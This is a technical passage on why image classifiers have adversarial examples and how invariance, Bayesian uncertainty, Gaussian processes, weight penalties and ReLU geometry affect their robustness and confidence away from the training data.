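The first step is to construct the balls. If x is a point in the enlarged training set with label 1, then p(x) = 1, and since p is continuous, there is some distance δ > 0 within which p stays above 1 − ε. The ball around x contains all inputs closer than δ to x, and the model is confident of class 1 at all of them. The same argument gives a ball around each point with label 0. The distance δ can differ from point to point.

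The next step deals with inputs outside all the balls. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, so it can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. This gives

H(p) ≥ I > H(ε).

Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and falls equally on both sides, so p must lie between ε and 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the model gives neither class a probability above 90%.

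Together, these steps cover every possible input. An input inside a ball gets the label of the training point at the centre, and an input outside all the balls gets "don't know". So the model is never confident far from the enlarged training set, and changing an input while keeping it inside the same ball cannot produce a confident answer for the other class.

For transformations that preserve lengths, such as rotations, the same δ works along the whole orbit. If x′ is within δ of a rotated copy of x, then rotating x′ back brings it within δ of x, and an invariant model gives the same output before and after this rotation. The union of the balls is then the set of inputs whose distance up to symmetry from some training point is less than that point's δ.

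As stated, the uncertainty condition contradicts continuity. Just inside the edge of the union of balls, one class has a probability above 1 − ε, so at the edge its probability is at least 1 − ε. But the edge lies outside the balls, where the condition requires the probability to be below 1 − ε. Two thresholds fix this. Let the balls be regions where the correct class has a probability above 0.8, and let "confident" still mean above 0.9. The probability can then be 0.85 at the edge, and every confident answer still lies inside a ball and has the right label.

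### Comparing models on the spheres

Gal and Smith use the spheres to compare several idealised models, each with a finite training set. The table gives their conclusions, except for the last two entries for the ordinary network, which I filled in using the same reasoning.

| Model | Errors on the spheres | Garbage examples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | possible | possible | high |
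| Rotation-invariant network | none | possible | full |
| BNN without invariance | none | none | low |
| Rotation-invariant BNN | none | none | full |
| RBF network without invariance | none | none | low |
| Rotation-invariant RBF network | none | none | full |
| Nearest neighbour with a distance limit | none | none | low |

The rotation-invariant network classifies every point on both spheres correctly, but its training loss depends only on the training points, so its output can take any value at other radii. Gal and Smith consider adding a third class for "don't know" but reject the idea because it would contain infinitely many radii, and one can't train on them all. This is less of a problem for the spheres than they suggest, since a few hundred radii would cover the range from 0 to 3 quite well, but it is a serious problem for photographs, which still vary in thousands of ways after accounting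 for rotations and shifts.

A BNN without invariance has the opposite problem of rejecting nearly all valid inputs, because its networks agree only at the training points and not at new points on the spheres. The RBF entries rely on the assumption that the network's output returns to 50% quickly enough with distance from the stored points.

Nearest neighbour is the easiest case to check with numbers. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so a classifier that answers only within 0.1 of a training point can't mislabel a point on either sphere. But new points almost never fall that close to a training point, so it nearly always abstains. If it measures distance up to rotation instead, one training point on each sphere is enough for full coverage, and it still rejects every radius outside 0.9 to 1.1 and 1.2 to 1.4. Gal and Smith similarly suggest measuring distances between features that already have the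 invariance. They also warn that a single distance limit may not suit real data, which are dense in some regions and sparse in others.

In each pair of models, adding invariance raises coverage, while the uncertainty condition prevents garbage examples. The proof works even if the only transformation is the identity, which leaves every input unchanged. The resulting model has no adversarial examples, but it may classify only inputs very close to its training points.

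### A Gaussian process on the radius

The entry for the rotation-invariant BNN depends on its prior. A rotation-invariant quadratic score, as in the shared-mean model with equal weights, becomes more confident as the radius grows, even with Bayesian averaging. To be uncertain at large radii, the model needs a prior over functions of the radius that can disagree there.

A Gaussian process (GP) can provide one. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, with a kernel giving their covariances. Very wide BNNs behave like GPs. Suppose the logit for the outer class is a function of the radius r alone, with prior mean 0, standard deviation 5 and the kernel

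k(r, r′) = 25·exp(−(r − r′)²/(2ℓ²)), with ℓ = 0.2.

This is called an RBF kernel, and ℓ is its length scale. The kernel makes logits similar at nearby radii and nearly independent at distant radii.

To keep the calculation exact, suppose that training fixes the logit at −5 for r = 1 and at +5 for r = 1.3. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give the general formulas for a GP's predictions. Write k₁ = exp(−(r − 1)²/0.08) and k₂ = exp(−(r − 1.3)²/0.08) for the correlations with the two training radii, and c = exp(−0.09/0.08) ≈ 0.325 for the correlation between the training radii. The formulas then reduce to

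mean logit = 5(k₂ − k₁)/(1 − c),

variance = 25·[1 − (k₁² + k₂² − 2c·k₁k₂)/(1 − c²)].

At r = 3, both correlations are below 10^(−15), so the mean is 0 and the variance is back to its prior value of 25. Some of the functions give a large positive logit and others an equally large negative one, so the averaged probability is one half.

| Radius | Outer class, GP on the radius | Outer class, invariant quadratic |
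|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 1.15 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 | 83% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 50% | almost 100% |

Both models are exactly rotation invariant and classify both spheres correctly. The GP assigns one class a probability above 90% only at radii between about 0.84 and 1.08 and between about 1.22 and 1.46.

This GP is a good example of the kind of classifier the theorem is meant to describe, but it doesn't quite satisfy the uncertainty condition. The mutual information is about 0.65 bits at radius 3, above the required 0.47, but only about 0.31 bits at radius 1.15. Every function must rise from −5 to +5 between the spheres, so many of them are close to zero halfway and give similar probabilities near 1/2, which keeps the mutual information low. The proof still works there, because it uses mutual information only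 to show that the averaged probability is not extreme.

### The trade between coverage and rejection

Suppose the kernel uses straight-line distance in 500 dimensions instead of the difference in radius. A typical new point on the inner sphere is nearly perpendicular to each training point xᵢ, so by Pythagoras its squared distance from xᵢ is about 1 + ‖xᵢ‖², while the origin's is ‖xᵢ‖². The origin is therefore closer to every training point than the new point is, and its correlation with each is larger by about the same factor, exp(1/(2ℓ²)).

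This makes the mean logit at the origin larger by that factor, with the same sign, and makes the variance smaller. If we treat the new point as exactly perpendicular to the training points, the model is more confident about the origin, a garbage input, than about a valid new input. No length scale changes this. With ℓ = 0.2 the model gives about 50% for both, and any ℓ long enough to make it confident about the new point also makes it confident about the origin. Measuring distance by radius removes the conflict, because a new inner point is then at distance 0 from an inner training point, while the origin is at distance 1.

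D'Angelo and Henning found a similar conflict on real images when they trained GPs to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. With a short length scale, the model could be uncertain about valid test digits. A long length scale is also unsuitable, because straight-line distance between images doesn't follow the shape of the data manifold. RBF-like kernels had the best test accuracy but were not especially good at recognising unfamiliar images.

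Building in a symmetry can also make a model worse at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a periodic function on a line with an RBF kernel, and again with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel cut the average squared test error from 0.029 to 0.014, although the margins of error were wide. But its uncertainty no longer rose away from the data, and they conclude that generalising well and rejecting unfamiliar inputs can conflict.

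By Gal and Smith's standard, the periodic model is behaving correctly. Shifting the input by one period is a symmetry, so a point far along the line can be on the orbit of a training point. The disagreement is about whether the symmetry still holds outside the range of the data, which the training data can't show. The model's extra confidence widens its coverage if the symmetry holds there, but is misplaced if it doesn't, because the model should then reject those inputs.

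### Exact Bayesian inference is not enough

A BNN can fail the uncertainty condition even if its average is computed exactly, although Gal and Smith's description of the ideal model as having "perfect" epistemic uncertainty may suggest otherwise. D'Angelo and Henning give a simple example. Suppose a model can represent only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out h, no uncertainty remains at any input, however far from the data. The inference is exact, but the prior contains too few functions for several to fit the data and differ elsewhere.

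The same problem arises with common networks. D'Angelo and Henning studied very wide ReLU networks, for which they could do exact inference by treating the labels as numbers to predict. On data from two concentric rings, much like the spheres in two dimensions, the networks were not highly uncertain in the gap between the rings or in the empty centre. On a simpler two-dimensional dataset, networks with cosine units behaved much more like the RBF kernel.

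Gal and Smith acknowledge that the condition depends on the architecture. They point out that a BNN with one layer of sine units approaches a GP with an RBF kernel as it gets wider, and cite Gal's PhD thesis for the observation that uncertainty also rises away from the data in deep ReLU networks. D'Angelo and Henning's results suggest that this rise isn't reliable in ReLU networks.

### How much the theorem proves

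The uncertainty condition rules out garbage examples directly, so for garbage the theorem assumes most of what it concludes. Its contribution is the argument that an attacker can't alter an input to get a confident wrong answer. Near a training point, continuity keeps the answer right, and farther away the model isn't confident.

Gal and Smith say they don't prove that such a model exists. They present the conditions as a target and ask which practical BNNs come close to it. The GP on the radius comes very close on the spheres, where the whole symmetry is known and only one number is left to learn. Nobody has a comparable construction for photographs.

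Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, object that it is unclear how to check the conditions in practice, because this requires verifying that the network is invariant under all the symmetries of the data. An engineer can build in a particular symmetry, such as rotation, and verify it by algebra, but nobody has a complete list of the changes that turn one picture of a cat into another. The uncertainty condition is at least as hard to check, because it covers every input outside the balls.

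The balls may also be tiny, because continuity guarantees only that δ is above zero. If the probability can change by up to 1,000 per unit of distance, the guaranteed radius at ε = 0.1 is only 0.0001. A model that is confident only that close to the orbits would satisfy the theorem but reject any photograph of a new cat.

Gal and Smith's reply on coverage starts from test accuracy. If the labels have no noise and a model makes no errors on the data distribution, it gives the right label at almost every valid input and at the transformed copies of those inputs, so it must already be invariant to the true symmetries except on a set of inputs with probability zero. They take test accuracy above 99% on MNIST as evidence that practical models come close to this, and conclude that the main difficulty with current BNNs is insufficient uncertainty, not low coverage.

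This reply has two weaknesses. First, accuracy includes correct answers given with only 51% probability, which coverage excludes because they aren't confident. Second, a network with an error rate near zero can still have errors close to almost every point, as the networks trained on the spheres did. Gal and Smith add that full coverage requires every valid input to be a transformed copy of some training point, and that this requirement is harder to formalise for models that aren't idealised.

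An attacker can still make an ideal model abstain. In the GP example, moving a point on the outer sphere inwards by 0.08 reduces the model's confidence to about 90%, and moving it slightly farther turns a correct answer into "don't know". This doesn't count as an error in the theorem. In a hospital that sends uncertain scans to a physician, such an attack would cause extra work but no wrong diagnoses.

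Detecting adversarial examples may be no easier than classifying them correctly. Feng and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Tramèr that a reliable detector of adversarial examples could be turned into a robust classifier, though a very slow one. They also altered unfamiliar images slightly to make Bayesian neural networks more certain about those images than about valid ones, so a detector rejected the valid images first.

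The definition of an adversarial example needs a correction too. If a point moves straight out from radius 1 to radius 1.3, a perfect classifier on the spheres confidently predicts one class at the start and the other at the end. Gal and Smith's definition makes this an adversarial example if 0.3 counts as a small change, because it doesn't require the true label to stay the same. The usual definition, as given by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, does require the label to stay the same.

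With that requirement, the theorem needs the further assumption that every input inside a ball has the same true label as its centre. A ball's size depends on the model's output, not the true labels, so if the model is confident too far from a picture of a 3, the ball around that picture could include some pictures of an 8. Jacobsen and colleagues study this opposite kind of error, where the true label changes but the prediction doesn't.

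### An experiment close to the ideal

Gal and Smith tested a BNN whose weights they sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). They wanted images whose probability they could calculate, so they made their own from MNIST. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that here compresses each image to two numbers and reconstructs it from them. The two numbers give each image a position in a plane. They then kept only the images of 0, 1 and 4, placed a small bell-shaped bump of probability at each image's position, and drew 5,000 new points from the sum of the bumps. The autoencoder turned these points into training images.

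Attacks on an ordinary network made the images less probable under this distribution, even while they still resembled the originals. The HMC network was also more uncertain about less probable images. Unlike on the spheres, the successful attacks on this dataset moved away from the data, into regions where a model with good uncertainty could detect them. Some of the images could be either of two digits, so the data don't meet the theorem's assumption of clean labels.

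Gal and Smith then used an attack that won a 2017 competition and compared it with random noise of the same size. For the HMC network, they drew a new set of weights at every step of the attack. The table shows the share of images whose predicted label changed and the average entropy of the predictions.

| Network | Maximum change | Label changed by attack | Label changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
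|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The attack did only slightly better than noise against the HMC network, by 0.04 at the smaller size and 0.09 at the larger. Against the ordinary network, it beat noise by 0.49 and 0.94. At the larger size, the attack changed nearly all of the ordinary network's answers, and the network assigned the new ones almost full probability, with an average entropy of 0.03. The HMC network's predictions became less certain, as the theorem would suggest.

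However, plain noise at the larger size changed 23% of the HMC network's labels, compared with 3% of the ordinary network's. The table also doesn't show how many of the changed answers were confident, which is what the theorem is about. An average entropy of 0.59 could include some confident errors.

The result also depends on the attack. Feng and colleagues used ten sets of weights per step and a larger maximum change of 0.3, and reduced an HMC network's accuracy on ordinary MNIST from 99% to below 1%.

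### Holes in dropout uncertainty

HMC is too slow for large networks. A common substitute is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units each time the network makes a prediction and treats the variation between predictions as uncertainty. Gal and Smith compared the two on real MNIST images. Dropout's uncertainty broadly followed HMC's but had "holes", regions far from the training data where dropout's predictions all agreed and HMC's didn't.

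Gal and Smith used the holes to build an attack that needs no knowledge of the network's weights. The attacker lays a grid over the autoencoder's two-dimensional plane, measures the model's uncertainty at each grid point, and picks points far from the training data where the uncertainty is low. Decoding these points gives garbage images. The attack got more than 90% confidence in 76% of cases, compared with 60% for a standard attack that uses the network's gradients. But they generated only 15 images, so the difference is two or three images.

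Averaging several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, filled some of the holes. With four networks, the success rate of the competition attack fell from 0.37 to 0.26 at a maximum change of 0.1. At 0.175 it fell from 0.91 to 0.79, so the attack still usually worked.

Gal and Smith also tried the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, using uncertainty to detect attacked images. They measured how often an attacked image got a higher uncertainty than a normal one, where guessing would give 0.5. A single dropout network scored 0.63 and an average of five scored 0.77. The test followed the set-up of another of their papers. Feng and colleagues later found errors in that paper's code, and its detector did no better than chance after they corrected the errors.

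All these experiments vary the quality of the uncertainty but not the invariance. The HMC network and the ordinary network used on the synthetic digits had the same convolutional design, so both had the same built-in tolerance of shifts. The results are therefore evidence only about the uncertainty condition. Testing the invariance condition would require comparing networks with and without a symmetry, using the same inference method for both.

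## Theory and tests: weights in directions the training data never vary

In the two-point example, both training points had a second coordinate of zero. Training could not determine the weight on that coordinate, and a bad value made the classifier almost certain at (0, 10). Image classifiers have many such weights. The corner pixels of MNIST are black in every picture, so the network always multiplies their weights by zero, and they don't affect the training loss. Nor does the weight on any weighted sum of pixels that is zero in every training image, even if each pixel in it varies.

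The training data vary only slightly in many other directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, 98 directions account for the same share. Weights in the remaining directions barely affect the classifier's output on the training images but can strongly affect its output on altered ones.

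### Tilting a boundary without changing its answers

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) studies this problem in linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin start from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector b points from one average image to the other. For any other linear classifier, with weight vector c, they measure the deviation angle δ between b and c.

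If the two average images are a distance D apart and the boundary passes through their midpoint, the distance from either average to the boundary is (D/2)·cos δ. When δ is 60 degrees, this distance is half its maximum, and at 87 degrees it is about 5%.

The angle can be large without reducing accuracy. Let z be a direction of length 1, perpendicular to b, in which no image varies. If the origin is at the midpoint, z·x = 0 for every image x. Tilting b (also scaled to length 1) towards z by an angle θ gives the weights cos θ·b + sin θ·z. This multiplies each image's score by cos θ and leaves its sign unchanged. In the two-point example, the weights (5, 5) have a tilt of 45 degrees, which reduces the boundary's distance from each point from 1 to 0.71 without changing either label.

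Directions with a little variance are almost as easy to tilt along as directions with none. In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Increasing the tilt along the second direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the images.

In practice, the size of the tilt depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The deviation angle was about 4 degrees at the strongest level and 83 degrees at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level, so removing all the tilt would have reduced accuracy. With weak regularisation, the classifier used low-variance directions to fit the last few training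 images, and its test error rose.

These classifiers never tilted along directions in which the data had no variance, because that can't improve the fit. The penalty also depends on the choice of coordinates. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction before training, a penalised classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change of about 10^(−18) was enough to fool it.

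They also dispute the argument that small changes add up to a large one because images have so many pixels. Adding pixels increases the effect of the attack, but it increases the original score in the same proportion. Enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels left the test error at 2.7% and made the changes needed to fool the classifier no harder to see.

### Random weights left over from initialisation

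A neural network can do worse than a support vector machine in directions where the training data don't vary, because its weights start at random values. In a ReLU network, each training example changes a first-layer weight vector by a multiple of that example. If all the examples lie in a linear subspace, the part of each weight vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its starting value.

Melamed and colleagues work out the consequences for a network with d inputs and m hidden units,

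N(x) = u₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + u_m·ReLU(w_m·x).

The data lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ, so there are ℓ directions in which they never vary. The initial first-layer weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. The output weights uᵢ are each set at random to +1/√m or −1/√m and stay fixed during training. Training uses no weight penalty.

Suppose k of the hidden units are active (have a positive input) at a point in the subspace. The slope of N perpendicular to the subspace is then the sum of k random leftover vectors, each multiplied by ±1/√m. Each leftover vector has a squared length of about ℓ/d, so the sum has a squared length of about kℓ/(md). The theorem says that the slope is at least

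√(kℓ/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

If half the units are active and the data never vary in half the directions, the slope is at least 0.35. At that slope, a logit of 5 falls to zero within a distance of about 14. For a photograph with 150,000 values of typical size 1, that distance is only about 4% of the input vector's length. For an MNIST-sized image with values of the same size, it is half the length, so the change is not small.

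A steep slope does not guarantee an adversarial example, because other units may switch on as the input moves. A second theorem therefore constructs a change that flips the predicted label. The change has the same direction for every input in the subspace and varies only in size. But the proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d), which allows at most three hidden units for 784-dimensional inputs. Melamed and colleagues call this a limitation of their proof technique, and it does not apply to the result about the slope.

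They prove that two remedies reduce the slope:

- **Smaller initial weights.** If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the slope is at most β√(2kℓ/m) with high probability. Reducing β from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) brings this below 1/√d.
- **A weight penalty.** With step size η and penalty strength λ, each training step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ. For 784 inputs, reaching the same bound takes a reduction by a factor of about 40, or roughly 37,000 steps if ηλ is 0.0001.

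These theorems bound the slope, not the distance to the nearest error, but for the penalty, a scaling argument also gives the distance. A perpendicular change z affects the output only through its products with the leftover weights. If those weights are 40 times smaller and the others are the same, an attacker has to make z exactly 40 times as large to get the same output.

Neither remedy helps against attacks within the subspace. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, and on points from a sphere that occupied 28 of 784 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made attacks perpendicular to the subspace harder but had almost no effect on attacks within it.

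Leftover weights also can't explain the errors on the two concentric spheres, because those spheres extend in all 500 directions, so training affects every weight. Melamed and colleagues leave open what happens on curved manifolds in general.

### Bayesian networks draw these weights from the prior

If a weight has no effect on a Bayesian neural network's fit to the training data, and the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network therefore has a new random value for that weight. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* for the weights on pixels that are always black and on any other linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. The MAP network, which uses only the most probable weights, sets these weights to zero under the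 usual normal prior.

The difference matters when test images are unlike the training images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a BNN sampled by HMC was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP network. On heavily pixelated versions, the BNN got 44% right and the MAP network got 69%.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly. They added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions with the least variance, which hurt the BNN's performance but had little effect on the MAP network's. Noise along the 50 directions with the most variance affected both about equally. The noise was random, so the BNN's errors don't depend on an adversary.

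Random weights with mean zero can still raise a hidden unit's average output, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero but keeps large positive ones. Suppose a hidden unit receives 1 from the ordinary pixels and v·t from a corner pixel, where t is the pixel's brightness and v is a random weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At t = 0 the unit's output is 1. At t = 0.1 its output averaged over v is still 1 to many decimal places, but at t = 5 the average is about 2.5.

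Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that is narrow in directions where the training inputs don't vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the prior covariance of a first-layer weight vector is αΣ + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is small. The weight vector's component along a given direction has prior variance αs² + ε, where s² is the variance of the inputs in that direction. If the inputs are constant in that direction, the prior variance is just ε.

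This prior made BNNs more accurate on most types of altered image, especially noisy ones, and brought their accuracy close to that of ensembles of ordinary networks. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the BNN was still less accurate than the MAP network, and for a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior helped little by itself.

### A theorem about slopes that cancel

The ReLU example shows why a Bayesian average can be stable under tiny changes and unstable under large ones. Carbone and colleagues study the tiny changes in very wide networks with unlimited training data, where every network in the average fits the labels perfectly on the whole data manifold. The loss is then zero everywhere on the manifold, so it has no slope along the manifold, and any remaining slope is perpendicular.

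Carbone and colleagues then show that for each such network there is another with the same outputs on the manifold but the opposite slope perpendicular to it at a given point. With a uniform prior, both networks have the same posterior probability. They conclude that these slopes cancel, leaving no direction for an attack that follows the average slope.

Showing that each network has an opposite doesn't by itself prove that the whole average is zero. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the earlier result as a conjecture on this point. They prove the cancellation for infinitely wide BNNs, which are Gaussian processes, when the data manifold is a linear subspace.

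A short symmetry argument also applies to a linear subspace. For any network in the average, reversing the part of each first-layer weight vector that is perpendicular to the subspace gives a new network. Under an independent normal prior with mean zero and equal variances, the two networks have the same prior probability. They also have the same outputs on the training data, so they fit the data equally well. At a point x + z, where x is in the subspace and z is perpendicular to it, the new network gives the output that the old one gives at x − z. The Bayesian average is therefore the same at x + z and x − z, so its perpendicular slope at x is zero.

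This argument holds at any width and with any amount of data, but it requires the exact posterior. Averaging n sampled networks leaves a slope about 1/√n times that of a single network, or 6% with 250 samples. That may be enough for an attack that uses only the sign of the slope, as Carbone and colleagues acknowledge. Under the symmetry, the average can also change with the length of z, as it does in the ReLU example.

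Carbone and colleagues also use their theory to explain why the bootstrap failed in Bekasov and Murray's experiment. They argue that resampling the data doesn't vary the networks in perpendicular directions. But the attack in that experiment never left the spheres, so perpendicular slopes can't have caused those errors.

### Attacks on practical Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST and found that gradient attacks had almost no effect. Their HMC network classified 97% of the attacked images correctly, compared with about 95% of ordinary test images. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy to 85%. They took these results as support for their theory, but a faulty attack would produce the same pattern.

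Feng and colleagues examined the code and found three faults:

- The attack averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. The first method gives most weight to networks that the attack has already fooled.
- Very large logits caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero.
- The code applied the softmax twice, which distorted the loss.

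They corrected these faults and attacked the same kinds of network again. The table shows accuracy on attacked MNIST images.

| Inference method | Attack | Originally reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | one step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | many steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational | one step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational | many steps | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Feng and colleagues don't give the attack size beside these figures, so a larger attack may account for part of the gap.

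They also trained their own networks and found no significant advantage for Bayesian ones. On MNIST, the many-step attack reduced the accuracy of their HMC network to below 1% and an ordinary network of the same design to 1.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to between 4% and 5% for three kinds of BNN and to 5% for an ordinary network.

HMC still had some ability to detect attacks. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A detector that rejects at random scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 87.5%. Against an attack on both the label and the uncertainty, HMC scored 60% on MNIST, while the Bayesian methods that need less computation scored between 18% and 27%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, HMC scored only 41%.

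These results don't contradict the theorem, which Feng and colleagues say they don't dispute. The theorem concerns the slope of an exact average at points on the manifold, for networks that make no errors there. The attacks changed images by substantial amounts and targeted averages of sampled networks, which do make errors on real data. They could also change an image in any direction, including directions in which the training data vary. Their success therefore doesn't show whether the perpendicular slopes had cancelled.

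Researchers are still working to separate the possible causes of adversarial examples. Some adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label in the training data but are easy to alter. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) introduces a measure that distinguishes these examples from "adversarial bugs", which do not rely on adding or removing such patterns. Errors due to leftover weights belong with the bugs, because a direction that never varies in the training data can't help predict the label.

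### Shrinking, averaging or using a symmetry

The two-point example shows how the three ways of handling an undetermined weight differ. Let the logit for class A be 5x₁ + v·x₂, where training determines the 5 but not v. The table gives the probability of A in four cases: v keeps its leftover value of 5, a penalty makes v 40 times smaller, a Bayesian average treats v as normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the flip symmetry sets v to zero.

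| Input | Leftover | Shrunk | Averaged | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| (1, −10) | almost 0% | 97.7% | 54% | 99.3% |
| (1, −100) | almost 0% | 0.06% | 50% | 99.3% |
| (0, 10) | almost 100% | 78% | 50% | 50% |
| (0, 100) | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% | 50% |

Shrinking the weight moves the errors farther from the data, and removes them only if the weight reaches zero. Averaging replaces a confident error with a 50% prediction, which provides the uncertainty that Gal and Smith's theorem requires. Using the symmetry gives a confident answer at (1, −100), which is better than the averaged model's 50% only if the symmetry still holds that far from the data.

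A penalty would also eventually set v to zero, and using one does not require knowing the symmetry. In a linear score, the symmetry therefore has no advantage over a strong enough penalty for a direction that never varies. The symmetry helps in directions of low variance, where a few noisy training examples can pull a weight away from zero despite the penalty, because an exact symmetry keeps that weight at zero.

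But a symmetry constrains the weights in only some directions. Two invariant linear scores give the same outputs on the training data exactly when the difference between their weight vectors is invariant and perpendicular to every training input. The weight in a direction therefore stays undetermined if the data never vary in that direction and every transformation leaves it unchanged.

For example, suppose the training photographs have 28 × 28 pixels and span only 100 of the 784 dimensions. A linear score's weights are then undetermined in the other 684 directions. Mirror symmetry requires pixels in mirrored positions to have equal weights, which leaves 392 weights to learn. The photographs can determine these weights in at most 100 directions, so at least 292 directions remain undetermined. An attacker can use any of them by adding a faint pattern that is its own mirror image.

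A symmetry can also determine a weight by tying it to others that affect the training loss. In a convolutional network, the filter that covers a black corner also covers the rest of the image, so training can still determine its weights. Izmailov and colleagues point out that this sharing removes the problem with individual pixels but not with patterns missing from every small patch of the training images. Shifting an image moves its patches without creating new patterns inside them. Their convolutional BNNs were still especially vulnerable to noise, which creates such patterns.

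The same symmetry determines less in a network with a curved score. If a transformation leaves an input unchanged, as the flip does for (1, 0), invariance forces the slope there to be zero in the direction that the transformation reverses. But a photograph of a cat is almost never its own mirror image, so mirror invariance requires only that the slope at the reflected photograph be the reflection of the slope at the original. Both slopes can be as steep as they could be without invariance.

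## Theory and tests: confidence far from the training data

A linear score grows with distance, so the two-point classifier is more confident at (10, 0) than at its training point (1, 0). ReLU networks behave similarly. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin.

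### Why the confidence tends to 1

Each ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The on-off patterns therefore divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. In region r the logits are V_r·x + a_r, where the matrix V_r has one row for each class. This also holds for networks with convolutional layers and max or average pooling.

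Now follow a ray outward through the points αx as α grows. The regions are convex, so the ray can't re-enter a region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the lead of class k over class l is

α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l),

where v_k is the row for class k. If v_k·x is larger than the value for every other class, all of these leads grow in proportion to α, and the softmax probability of class k tends to 1.

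The theorem assumes that no region has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the largest value. Temperature scaling only moves the high confidence farther from the training data.

Hein and colleagues also tested how far out one has to go. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting inputs are not valid images, because their pixel values are too large. But when the values were clipped back to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images. (At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so these are mostly very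 bright images.)

### Why averaging over a group doesn't help

Suppose an engineer makes a network f invariant to a finite group of n linear maps by averaging its logits:

f̄(x) = [f(g₁x) + … + f(g_n x)]/n.

The averaged network is still linear in pieces:

1. For a single map g, the function f(gx) is linear plus a constant wherever gx stays inside one region of f. The set of such x is also a flat-sided region, because g is linear and invertible.
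2. If f has M regions, choosing one for each of the n maps and intersecting them gives at most Mⁿ smaller regions, which together cover the whole space.
3. Inside each small region, all n terms are linear plus a constant, so their average is too.

The theorem therefore also applies to f̄, provided that its rows still differ, but averaging can make different rows equal. For example, if the group consists of the identity and the map from x to −x, every linear score w·x averages to zero, and the confidence is 50% everywhere.

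Such exact cancellation is unusual in a trained ReLU network. With two classes and a single logit, the logit eventually changes at a constant rate along each direction. The averaged network's rate is the mean of the original rates over the direction's orbit. Suppose the original rates are 3 along one direction and 1, −2 and −1 along its rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Their mean is 0.25. Ignoring constants, the original logit reaches 5 at a distance of about 1.7 along the first direction, and the averaged network still becomes falsely confident, but its logit only reaches 5 at a distance of 20.

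Averaging the probabilities does better in this example. Far from the training data, two of the four copies give the first class a probability near 1 and two give it a probability near 0, so the average is 50%. But this works only if the copies' predictions differ, and in a network that is already invariant they are always the same.

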